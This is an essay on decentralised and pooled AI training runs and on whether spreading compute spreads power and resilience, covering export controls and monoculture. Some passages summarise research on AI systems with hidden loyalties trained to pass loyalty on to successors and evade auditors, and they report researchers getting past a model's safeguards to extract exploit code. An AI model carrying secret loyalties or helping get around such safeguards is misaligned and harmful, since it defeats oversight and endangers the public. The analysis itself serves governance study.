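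Each participant trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then everyone spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were training 94.5 per cent of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1 was about 82 per cent, because training paused for more than eight minutes after every 38 minutes.

Lidin and colleagues give connection speeds of at most 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which are too slow for the reported times. A 146-fold compressed update for a model this size is about 2 gigabytes, which would take more than two minutes to upload at 110 megabits a second. The times make sense if the speeds are actually in megabytes a second, in which case participants needed connections far faster than most homes have.

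An open run has to deal with people who want the reward without doing the work. Covenant AI paid participants through Bittensor, a blockchain whose governance later came into dispute, and used a system called Gauntlet to decide who had earned payment. Each round, a central program called the validator samples participants. It measures the model's loss on a small amount of text before and after applying a participant's update, and the participant's score depends on the improvement. The validator keeps a running ranking so that one lucky or unlucky round has little effect. It also assigns each participant their own portion of the training data. If an update lowers the loss more on other text than on that portion, the participant gets a negative score, since they may have copied someone else's work.

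The best-scoring updates are then adjusted so that no unusually large one dominates, and averaged. About 24 participants were typically submitting updates at once, so replacements were ready when someone dropped out. Gauntlet is good at catching laziness and copying, but it might miss a saboteur whose updates improve ordinary predictions while also planting hidden behaviour, because it mainly tests whether the loss goes down.

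The run also had two central points of dependence. The validator chose whose work counted, and participants exchanged their updates through storage rented from Cloudflare, an American internet company, which could have interrupted the run by closing their accounts. Covenant-72B was therefore not fully decentralised by Kryś and colleagues' strict definition, although its hardware had many owners.

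The table compares the model, before any chat training, with INTELLECT-1 and two models trained on conventional clusters, LLM360 K2 (an open research model) and Llama 2 70B (released by Meta in 2023). The scores are percentages of correct answers on standard multiple-choice tests.

| Test | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10^22 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
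| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 71.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 44.8 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.4 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 43.8 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 70.3 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 63.3 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

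Covenant-72B used a little over half the compute of Llama 2 70B, but beats it on two of the seven tests and comes within about a point on two more. Covenant AI had newer and better-filtered training text, and finished with a short phase on higher-quality data that included worked instructions, so this doesn't mean that decentralised training is more efficient. K2, which used a similar amount of compute to Covenant-72B, is probably a fairer comparison, and the results there are mixed.

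After chat training, Covenant-72B scored 63.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The chat versions of Llama 2 70B and K2 scored 52.2 and 79.0 per cent respectively. But Covenant-72B led both by a wide margin on a test of following instructions exactly.

So in 2026 a decentralised run could roughly match a good open model from 2023. Llama 2 was behind the frontier even then, so Covenant-72B trails the best models by close to three years or more (its capability lag).

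### Runs on smaller machines

People with ordinary graphics cards need a different approach, because a full copy of the model won't fit on one card. Training even an 8.6-billion-parameter model takes nearly 140 gigabytes of memory, and a good gaming card has 24 or 32. The company Pluralis splits the model so that each participant holds only some of its layers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) describes the company's largest run, Pluralis-8B, which lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026. The run processed 500 billion tokens and used 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifteenth of Covenant-72B's compute.

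Pluralis cut the model into seven stages, with several machines holding a copy of each. A piece of text passes through one machine per stage, and the corrections come back along the same route, so the machines must constantly exchange intermediate results. For a single 4,096-token passage, these come to about 671 megabits at each boundary between stages. Sending them over a 200-megabit-per-second connection takes more than three seconds, far longer than the calculation itself. Pluralis therefore designed the model so that about 51 numbers per token are enough to reconstruct the 5,120 that would normally cross the boundary, about a 100-fold reduction. Machines holding the same stage also average 5 per cent of their parameters in the background every 20 steps to keep their copies similar.

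The system coped well with unreliable participants. Contributors used 330 machines over the 40 days, with about 60 connected at any time, and Avraham and colleagues counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures. When many machines left at once, about two-thirds of the way through, the loss jumped briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps. The loss stayed close to that of a reference run in a conventional cluster, but the reference run covered less than half as many steps and used the same compression, so the comparison cannot show how the compression affected the loss. In a smaller test, with a model of about a billion parameters, the compression did no visible harm. The run processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a standard H100 cluster would, so it needed about 1.6 times as much hardware for the same speed.

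Gaming cards powered 55 per cent of the contributors' machines, and workstation or data-centre cards powered the rest, so "mostly consumer hardware" needs some qualification. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, far more than a home computer, so many participants were probably renting servers. They also needed a download speed of at least 200 megabits a second to join.

Pluralis supplied much of the hardware itself. It ran the first and last stages alone, which accounted for 30 per cent of the computing power, and kept four machines in each of the five middle stages. If those 20 machines were the same type as its others, Pluralis supplied more than half of the total. It also decided who could join, and only its machines did the averaging. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

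The company has since tried to reduce that dependence. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, participants in a September 2026 run passed intermediate results directly to each other, rather than through central programs as in the Pluralis-8B run. The new model, Pluralis-13B, was larger but was trained on only 62.4 billion tokens. That works out to about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, a sixth of the compute used for Pluralis-8B.

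Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across scattered hardware than pre-training, but it needs a pre-trained model to start from. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a run in which 14 Apple computers in Paris, Zurich, Dublin and Toronto generated the model's attempts at a task and a single B200 did the training. The 8.3-billion-parameter model had to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers, and its success rate rose from 29 to 63 per cent. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes in a similar way on a 32-billion-parameter model, but Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which the trained model seemed to do worse than the one it started from. They could not tell whether the decentralised method was the cause.

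### Can pooled runs catch up?

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest centralised ones. Decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in 2031, roughly five and a half years later.

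Epoch doubts that decentralised runs can keep growing so fast, mainly because it is hard to assemble enough chips. Bandwidth is a smaller obstacle. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the available techniques, local steps and rounding to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits and sending only a quarter of the entries would allow a model eight times as large over the same connections. Training that model would take about 64 times the compute, since larger models also need more text. Epoch uses two earlier networks to estimate how many chips a decentralised project could attract.

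Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP a second at its peak in 2020. That is about thirty times the rate implied by Covenant-72B's settings, roughly 8 × 10^16. A hundred days at the peak rate would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the training of GPT-4. But an AI training run on the same machines would lose much of that speed to communication, because it doesn't split into pieces that volunteers can run separately, as protein simulations do.

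The other is Bitcoin, whose miners earn money by running specialised computers. Epoch values their equipment and buildings at about $30 billion. The same money would pay for an AI site of about one gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin machines can't train AI, so the comparison only gives an idea of how much investment a paid network might attract.

Epoch concludes from these cases that decentralised networks might grow between 30 and 3,000 times larger. If training runs also lasted longer, the networks could train models with 50 to 5,000 times more compute than they had used so far. Epoch thinks this leaves room for three to six more years of growth at the current rate. That estimate seems too high. At 20 times a year, a 50-fold increase takes 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. Growth would reach even the upper limit before 2031, when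 the two trends would meet.

Growth may already have slowed. The biggest run in Epoch's comparison, Nous Research's 40-billion-parameter Consilience, used about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Covenant-72B used 1.7 times as much. Staying on the trend would require completing a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2026, twelve times as much as Covenant-72B used.

The large companies have little reason to join such networks, because they can build more efficient data centres of their own. They can also adopt any technique that works. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) develops DiLoCo for multi-site training, with a central program that merges updates from separate groups of chips without waiting for groups that have broken down. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, a conventional set-up spent 40 per cent of its time on useful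 work even with automatic recovery, compared with 86 per cent when the chips were split into 16 groups. Methods that help volunteer networks cope with dropouts are therefore useful to the large companies too. The start-ups have far less money for hardware. By mid-2025 the best-known ones had raised about $145 million in total, while Anthropic spent more than sixty times as much on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

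In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Alexander Long (2024) is much more optimistic about scale. He works at Pluralis and co-wrote the *Agora* paper, so he has a stake in the idea. He agrees that volunteers will never match the big companies, but argues that a network that pays its members could assemble far more computing power than any company has. He also uses Bitcoin as evidence, but measures it by electricity. Meta planned to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, which would draw 0.24 gigawatts. Bitcoin miners used around 150 terawatt-hours in 2022, an average of 17 gigawatts, or about 70 times as much.

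That ratio has fallen quickly. OpenAI's data centres alone had reached 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025, which cut Bitcoin's lead over a single AI company to about nine times. Electricity is also a misleading measure because AI hardware costs much more per watt than mining machines. At Epoch's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt of AI capacity, 17 gigawatts would cost about $500 billion. Bitcoin shows that payment can attract tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment from scattered owners, but Long's claim requires far more.

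Mining is also much easier to organise than training. Miners hardly need to communicate, and anyone can check a miner's answer almost instantly. Checking a gradient is much harder, and Long lists this among the problems a paid network would still have to solve. Gauntlet is a partial solution, but it relies on a central validator. Long's plan pays contributors with shares in the finished model, which works only if no participant can extract the model's weights and people expect the model to earn enough to cover their costs. If it looked that profitable, hyperscalers could join with their own data centres, as Long points out, and they would then own much of the model.

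## The argument that wide access spreads power

Many supporters of pooled training and national clusters fear what a few companies or governments could do if nobody else had advanced AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. Advanced AI will give decisive power to whoever controls it.
2. Whoever controls training compute controls advanced AI.
3. Spreading training compute therefore spreads power.
4. The world is safer when power is spread.

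The third step follows from the first two less easily than it seems to, because it depends on how power grows with compute. If power grows roughly in proportion to compute, someone with 1 per cent of the world's chips has about 1 per cent of the power that AI brings, but if whoever has the best model wins every contest, that person may have none.

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They call a concentration of power extreme if AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses it to disempower most people, and nobody can reverse the result. A company that became very rich without disempowering most people would not qualify.

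### Coups without human helpers

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse an order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could free a leader from this dependence.

One route to a coup is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single person. Suppose an army buys robot soldiers whose developers trained them to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settled which comes first. If the head of state gave an illegal order, the robots would carry it out in some situations. A plotter would not need the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep the rest from intervening.

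AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might order the systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could do the same to its successors, until some of them were running a country's weapons. In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model without anyone noticing, because it would take a lot of technical work and the deception would be crude. It would get easier once AI did most of the development and few people were watching.

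Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers, or a government could merge them into one project. The first developer to automate AI research might pull far ahead of the others. Within each company, fewer people could have access as managers restrict dangerous capabilities and replace researchers with AI.

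Wide access to compute most directly addresses the danger of one group having exclusive access to advanced AI capabilities. Forethought argues that if everyone had these capabilities, different groups could keep each other in check. Several equally capable developers could also help guard against AI with secret loyalties, because their systems could monitor one another. But wide access would not necessarily prevent AI from being openly loyal to a leader. Even with a thousand AI developers, a president could fill the civil service with AI that obeys only him, as long as one developer was willing to supply it.

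All of this requires AI that outperforms the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. The two kinds of loyalty also require governments or armies to rely on such systems. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says power might stay spread without anyone planning it. For example, AI that improves itself might soon run into limits, which would let slower developers catch up, and competition might keep good models available to the public. The guide also notes that taking over one government falls far short of making all the important decisions in the world. The first step of the argument is therefore a forecast, though it does not have to be very likely to justify precautions.

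### Losing power without a coup

People could also lose their influence because nobody needs their work. Drago and Laine make this case in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), whose title refers to the "resource curse" of countries that depend on oil or minerals. Most governments benefit from educating their citizens, because educated people earn more and pay more tax. A government that relies on oil revenue has less reason to educate them. If AI did most of the work, companies and governments could rely on income from AI in much the same way.

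Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022. Oil provides about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If the share from taxes on AI companies approached those oil shares, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

Drago and Laine's own examples suggest that the curse is avoidable. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Norway did better than either, but it had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil, so institutions matter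 a great deal. However, oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies, and Drago and Laine expect AI to remove that need as well.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a similar loss of influence that requires no greed or hostility. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, so companies have to serve people and employ them. As AI becomes better and cheaper than human workers, companies that keep their staff will lose business to those that don't. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. Each decision may be sensible on its own, but together they could leave people with little money or influence.

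Spreading compute may not be enough to prevent this kind of disempowerment. A hundred AI companies would compete at least as fiercely as three, and each would have the same reason to replace its workers. States that wanted to protect their citizens' role could fall behind those that didn't. Having more developers would make a monopoly less likely, but most people could still be left without economic leverage.

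How soon this could happen is very uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, leading AI researchers gave even odds that AI would be able to do every human task by 2047. Their even-odds date for the automation of every occupation was 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so the gap between the answers suggests that neither date is very reliable as a forecast.

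Drago and Laine want ordinary people to own part of the AI economy, which is a much stronger form of wide access than adding a few more companies. They imagine AI agents that each know one person's tastes and judgement, work for that person and earn them a taxable income. Pooled training is a small part of their plan, which also includes cheap open models, eventually a powerful graphics chip in every home, control over personal data, better tools for workers and stronger democratic institutions.

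They also cite the shift from bronze to iron weapons as an example of hardware changing who holds power. Bronze weapons were very effective, but bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm large numbers of foot soldiers. Power spread and economic inequality fell. AI chips are now more like bronze, because they are expensive and one manufacturer makes nearly all the leading ones. If the comparison holds, new owners will gain much more power when good chips become cheap than when a government buys another expensive cluster.

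### What chips cannot buy

The second step in the argument is that control of training compute brings control of advanced AI. Anthropic and OpenAI complicate this claim because they are among the leading developers but rent nearly all their hardware. The companies that rent it to them can threaten to cut them off, but don't own the models as a result. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that Forethought uses as a sign of who is at the frontier. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had never led, although they also had enormous numbers of chips.

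Compute is therefore necessary for training a frontier model but falls well short of being sufficient. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which proposes a method for training on many small machines, also lists cloud infrastructure, data, talent and routes to market among the things that shape who can produce AI. Some of these are easier to spread than others:

- **Weights** are easy to copy. Whoever steals or downloads the weights of a model gets its abilities without the training cluster. They do not automatically get the ability to build its successor.
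- **Talent** takes years to develop and tends to gather where there is money and compute. A group that cannot afford its own experiments has to rely on what others publish.
- **Data** for pre-training is mostly public text, but records of how people use a popular product are not. Companies with many users have an advantage here that more chips would not remove.
- **Money** can buy or rent most of the rest, including people. A grant for a cluster that doesn't cover staff, electricity and replacement chips may produce very little.

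Because model weights are easy to copy, people could gain a good deal of power without any training hardware if leading developers released their best models. But they would depend on those developers to keep releasing new ones. Having their own compute would be insurance against the releases stopping, though only if they also had the people and data to train models with it.

### Whether small owners can check large ones

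*BlockTrain* makes an optimistic argument for the third step, that networks of small owners can train capable models without a large data centre if developers can break training into pieces that suit ordinary machines. Runs by Covenant AI and Pluralis have shown that this works on a modest scale. It is less clear whether it gives anyone the power to resist a frontier developer, since Covenant-72B trailed the best models by roughly three years or more.

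The amount of hardware would matter even if everyone had the same model. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using enough hardware to run nearly 5,000 times as many copies of a model as the participants in an average round of the Covenant-72B training run could, and almost 200 times as many as Abu Dhabi's government cloud could. These ratios exaggerate the difference somewhat, because OpenAI needs much of its hardware to serve customers, but a company planning to seize power might stop serving them and use that hardware itself.

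Whether a weaker model can hold a stronger one in check depends on the task. Drago and Laine suggest using AI to track which companies lobbied for a law and what they changed in it. A model a few years behind the frontier might do this well, because the hard part is getting the documents. Finding a secret loyalty in a frontier model is harder, and Forethought warns that auditors could miss one because the company's AI is better than theirs. An old model would also be a poor defence against a new one that finds software flaws nobody else knows about.

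More generally, the answer depends on how much extra intelligence helps. It can help a great deal in a race, such as to make a discovery first or to beat other traders in a financial market. It helps less when success depends on a missing piece of information or a slow physical process. Drago and Laine know of no general argument that settles which case is more typical. But if AI begins to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months could become enormous, and a network three years behind would have little chance of restraining anyone.

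New training methods might narrow the gap, but large companies can adopt them too, so Kryś and colleagues expect the hyperscalers to keep their lead. Methods that reduce communication during training still need as much computing. High-speed memory, which can make up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, also keeps good hardware out of most people's reach.

Compressing updates helps small, scattered owners of hardware much more than it helps hyperscalers, relative to what each could do before. Hyperscalers already have fast links inside their data centres, so they benefit mainly when they train across several sites. Scattered owners may be unable to do a training run at all without compression. A method that gets more learning out of each FLOP would help everyone about equally and leave the ratio between them unchanged.

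For now, small owners of training hardware mostly gain independence. They can keep a decent model running when a supplier cuts them off and adapt it without asking permission. Limiting a frontier developer's power takes far more compute, and the actors most plausibly able to do it are rival companies, large states, or groups of states that share their machines.

### Who governs a pooled network

Even when the hardware belongs to many people, someone has to decide how the network pays them and when its software changes. Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B through Bittensor, a network that pays for AI work in its own cryptocurrency, TAO. On 9 April 2026, a month after releasing the model, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of running the network himself while claiming publicly that no one did, according to The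 Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026).

Dare alleged that Steeves had cut off new tokens to Covenant's subnets, taken away the team's power to moderate its own discussion channels, withdrawn support for its infrastructure and sold large amounts of tokens to pressure the company. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours.

Steeves replied the next day and denied having any power to suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He wrote that he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's three subnets because the subnets were not running, and that the sales affected their payments just as anyone else's would have. He said the sales came to less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had stopped Dare from deleting posts for a while because, he said, Dare was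 removing honest criticism, and he said he later let Dare delete posts again. He said he was puzzled by the charge about infrastructure. He did not respond to the broader claim that he controlled the network.

BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, a German news report on the dispute, noted that nobody had independently confirmed Dare's allegations. Whether or not they were true, three people held the keys needed to approve upgrades to the network. According to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*, a guide from a Swiss cryptocurrency site, the blockchain ran on "proof of authority", a system in which approved operators write the official record, and the Opentensor Foundation controlled it. Contributing chips to the network did not give people a share of that authority.

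Steeves's version also leaves a wealthy person with considerable influence. If payments to a subnet depend on trading in its tokens, a large holder can reduce the subnet's income by selling, without any special privilege. Spreading hardware while money stays concentrated may therefore shift power from hardware owners to wealthy token holders.

Unlike customers of a hosted model, the participants could leave and take their chips and knowledge with them. Covenant AI said it would continue its work elsewhere, and its departure cost everyone who held TAO money. The risk of such departures gives the people in charge a reason to behave well. The threat of leaving works best when contributors have another network to go to and can agree to move together.

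### Rulers with compute of their own

The last step, that spreading power is safer, depends on who gains the power. An autocrat's national cluster spreads compute among states but can strengthen the ruler at home, and Kulveit and colleagues explain why this could be worse than earlier kinds of autocracy. Rulers have always had to avoid antagonising the soldiers and police who keep them in office, and they have needed an educated workforce to compete with other countries. They argue that in South Korea and Taiwan, investment in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy two generations later. If AI could do the work and put down protests, a ruler would have much less reason to make such concessions.

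Democracies are vulnerable too. Governments often have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. Forethought points out that cheap AI labour could let a leader enforce tax or planning laws in full, but only against political opponents.

A ruler who buys AI from a foreign company faces some limits, because the supplier can refuse to let its models help with repression and the government cannot rewrite the terms of service by itself. A ruler who trains his own model on his own cluster avoids those limits. However, surveillance requires hardware for running models far more than hardware for training them, and a government can already download capable models and adapt them. Withholding large clusters from autocrats would probably reduce their power slightly without preventing this kind of abuse. Drago and Laine, who otherwise want AI to spread widely, accept that restricting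 what totalitarian states can do with it helps prevent power concentration.

The same cluster might still protect a population from domination by another country, which many people would object to even if that country treated them well. Forethought worries that whoever seized power in the leading AI country might then control the rest of the world. A middle-sized democracy with its own compute has a better chance of resisting that. Whether the cluster makes its citizens safer overall depends on whether courts, a legislature and a free press can find out how the government uses it and stop abuses.

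Separate centres of power may not restrain each other. Kulveit and colleagues note that tobacco companies spent decades using their wealth to influence both governments and public attitudes. Some remedies could also create new dependence. If a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend less on the companies and more on the state. Spreading power makes the world safer when those who hold it have both the means and a motive to oppose one another's abuses. If they would rather cooperate at the public's expense, adding more of them may do little good.

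### Sharing access and oversight instead

Forethought's main remedy is to let more people use and inspect frontier systems, and most of this does not require them to own a cluster. Its report proposes that access depend on what a system can do. Developers would share AI that is good at strategy with the public, or at least with all political parties, auditors and some foreign governments. AI that is good at hacking would go first to the people who protect critical systems. Auditors and employees would have access to AI that can do AI research, so that they could look for secret loyalties. Weapons development would stay restricted, but several government bodies would supervise it.

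Auditors would also need access to a model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the code that produced it. Companies would log what their executives do with the most powerful systems and protect employees who report wrongdoing. No single person could command enough military AI to stage a coup. These measures address all three of Forethought's mechanisms, including a leader's openly loyal workforce, which wider ownership of chips would hardly affect. They also avoid giving dangerous capabilities to everyone who can buy or pool enough hardware.

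The weakness of these safeguards is that the people being supervised would provide much of the access. A company can withdraw a hosted model or hide what its internal systems can do. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards while seizing power, though it expects this to be harder if several parties have to agree.

Oversight of this kind was still weak in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, criticizes the commitment for leaving audits to the companies' own boards and giving no public authority the job of receiving reports or punishing violations. Without outside enforcement, the commitment gives citizens little protection if a company's board sides with its chief executive.

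Sharing access cannot completely replace independent hardware. Auditors need enough compute under their own control to run and test a model. Forethought also wants armies to buy AI from several unconnected developers, so that one developer's secret loyalties could not compromise every weapon. It suggests supporting frontier development in more than one country as well. These measures call for a handful of independent organisations with very large clusters, far fewer owners than most supporters of pooled training have in mind.

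## The argument that wide access makes societies more resilient

Resilience is the ability to keep functioning after a failure or an attack, and to recover from it. It often occurs where power is spread out, but either can exist without the other. For example, a monopoly with backup data centres on several continents could be very resilient, and a hundred independent countries could all be fragile if they ran the same faulty model.

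Supporters expect wide access to make societies more resilient because people with their own hardware are harder to cut off, different models are less likely to fail in the same way, and there would be more developers to build protections and look for faults. Two American decisions in 2026 made the worry about being cut off much more concrete.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking and other misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that used it to defend computer systems. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to either version without a licence. In his letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the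 restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 from 26 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after it was switched off.

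The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the tests, weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, people all over the world lost access to a model because of an ability they could easily have found in other models.

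US export controls had for years focused on chips and the tools behind AI, so restricting foreigners' use of a model was a major escalation (LBC, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*). Later that month, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Fortune (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. By mid-October the administration had still not published its framework, so it was unclear which models the framework covered or whether companies could share them with other governments. Tech Policy Press reported alarm among foreign governments about relying on American AI.

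The damage in June was probably limited, because Anthropic's other models kept working and most customers could switch to a slightly older one. Anyone with a downloaded open-weight model and the hardware to run it could also have kept using that. These users only needed to run a model, so the episode is a better argument for spreading open weights and inference hardware than for spreading training clusters. Training hardware would matter more if a cut-off lasted for years, because the downloaded models would gradually fall behind newer ones.

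### The November 2026 chip rule

The second decision affected training directly. Chinese developers cannot freely import Nvidia's best chips, so many had rented them in data centres abroad, especially in South-East Asia. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November, suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or a few other countries, including Russia and Iran. Chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule if their owner starts using them for such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Some operators that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

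The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100-equivalents. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives it as about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is consistent if these are the newer Blackwell models. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 100 days of training on that much hardware would come to

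760 × (4 × 10^14) × (8.6 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP,

slightly more than South Korea used for A.X K1. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough in one place to train a respectable model, but nowhere near enough for a frontier one.

Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) expect the effect to vary between companies. Moonshot and Alibaba depend heavily on foreign data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been adapting their systems to Huawei's chips and should have a head start.

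Having a domestic chip supplier has not fully protected Zhipu, however. Its next flagship model, with about 3 trillion parameters, was already late, and the new rule could delay it into 2027. It was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Zhipu had therefore been relying on American models as well as foreign compute.

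Most Chinese businesses that use AI have barely noticed the restrictions. According to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the founder of an education technology company told AFP that very few firms building AI applications train their own models, and that those that do can manage without the most powerful hardware. This again suggests that losing access to training compute slows future progress much more than it disrupts everyday services.

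The restrictions could make China less dependent on foreign chips over time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects Chinese models to fall further behind at first, but the industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions as it moves to domestic chips. That move would also leave Washington with less influence over how Chinese companies develop AI, which is a drawback if that influence could help prevent an accident.

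### Independence that still needs a supplier

A national cluster protects its owner from some kinds of cut-off. For example, nobody abroad can easily stop the owner from running a model whose weights are already on the cluster's disks. But nearly all such projects buy their chips from Nvidia, so one government can affect many of them at once, as it did with the November rule. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of fears that buyers there will pass the chips on to China.

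The rule makes an exception for certain buyers headquartered in the United States, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American cloud company may therefore be able to equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while the Malaysian government would need one. The rule makes it harder for these five countries to own hardware and easier for them to keep relying on hardware that others own.

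Existing chips would keep working if supplies stopped, but how long a cluster remained useful would depend on its purpose. A hospital system might run on the same hardware for years. A developer trying to stay near the frontier would fall behind quickly, because the compute used for leading models has been growing about fivefold a year. After two years without new chips, its compute relative to the frontier would have fallen by a factor of about 25, a loss it could offset only with more efficient methods that the leaders lacked.

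Full independence would avoid this problem, but the Center for European Policy Analysis estimates that it would cost Europe almost $600 billion over ten years, or about $60 billion a year. Europe would get some of that back by selling computing services, and might also value the independence for political reasons. As insurance alone, though, it would have to prevent an average of about $60 billion in losses a year to pay for itself. Contracts with several suppliers, stored copies of open models and enough local hardware to run them would protect essential services for much less, although they would do little for a country that wants its own frontier developer.

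### Why a better model can make everyone worse off

Being able to run AI during a cut-off is not enough if the AI is faulty. When many people depend on the same system, they share its mistakes. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

A shared system can do harm even when nothing unusual happens, contrary to what that comparison suggests. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, using a model of two firms that each want to hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. To rank the candidates, a firm can use its own judgement or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

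If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the next name on the first firm's list. If they rank separately, the second firm assesses the candidates afresh and may pick a good one that the first firm overlooked. The algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, but not accurate enough to make up for the lost second opinion.

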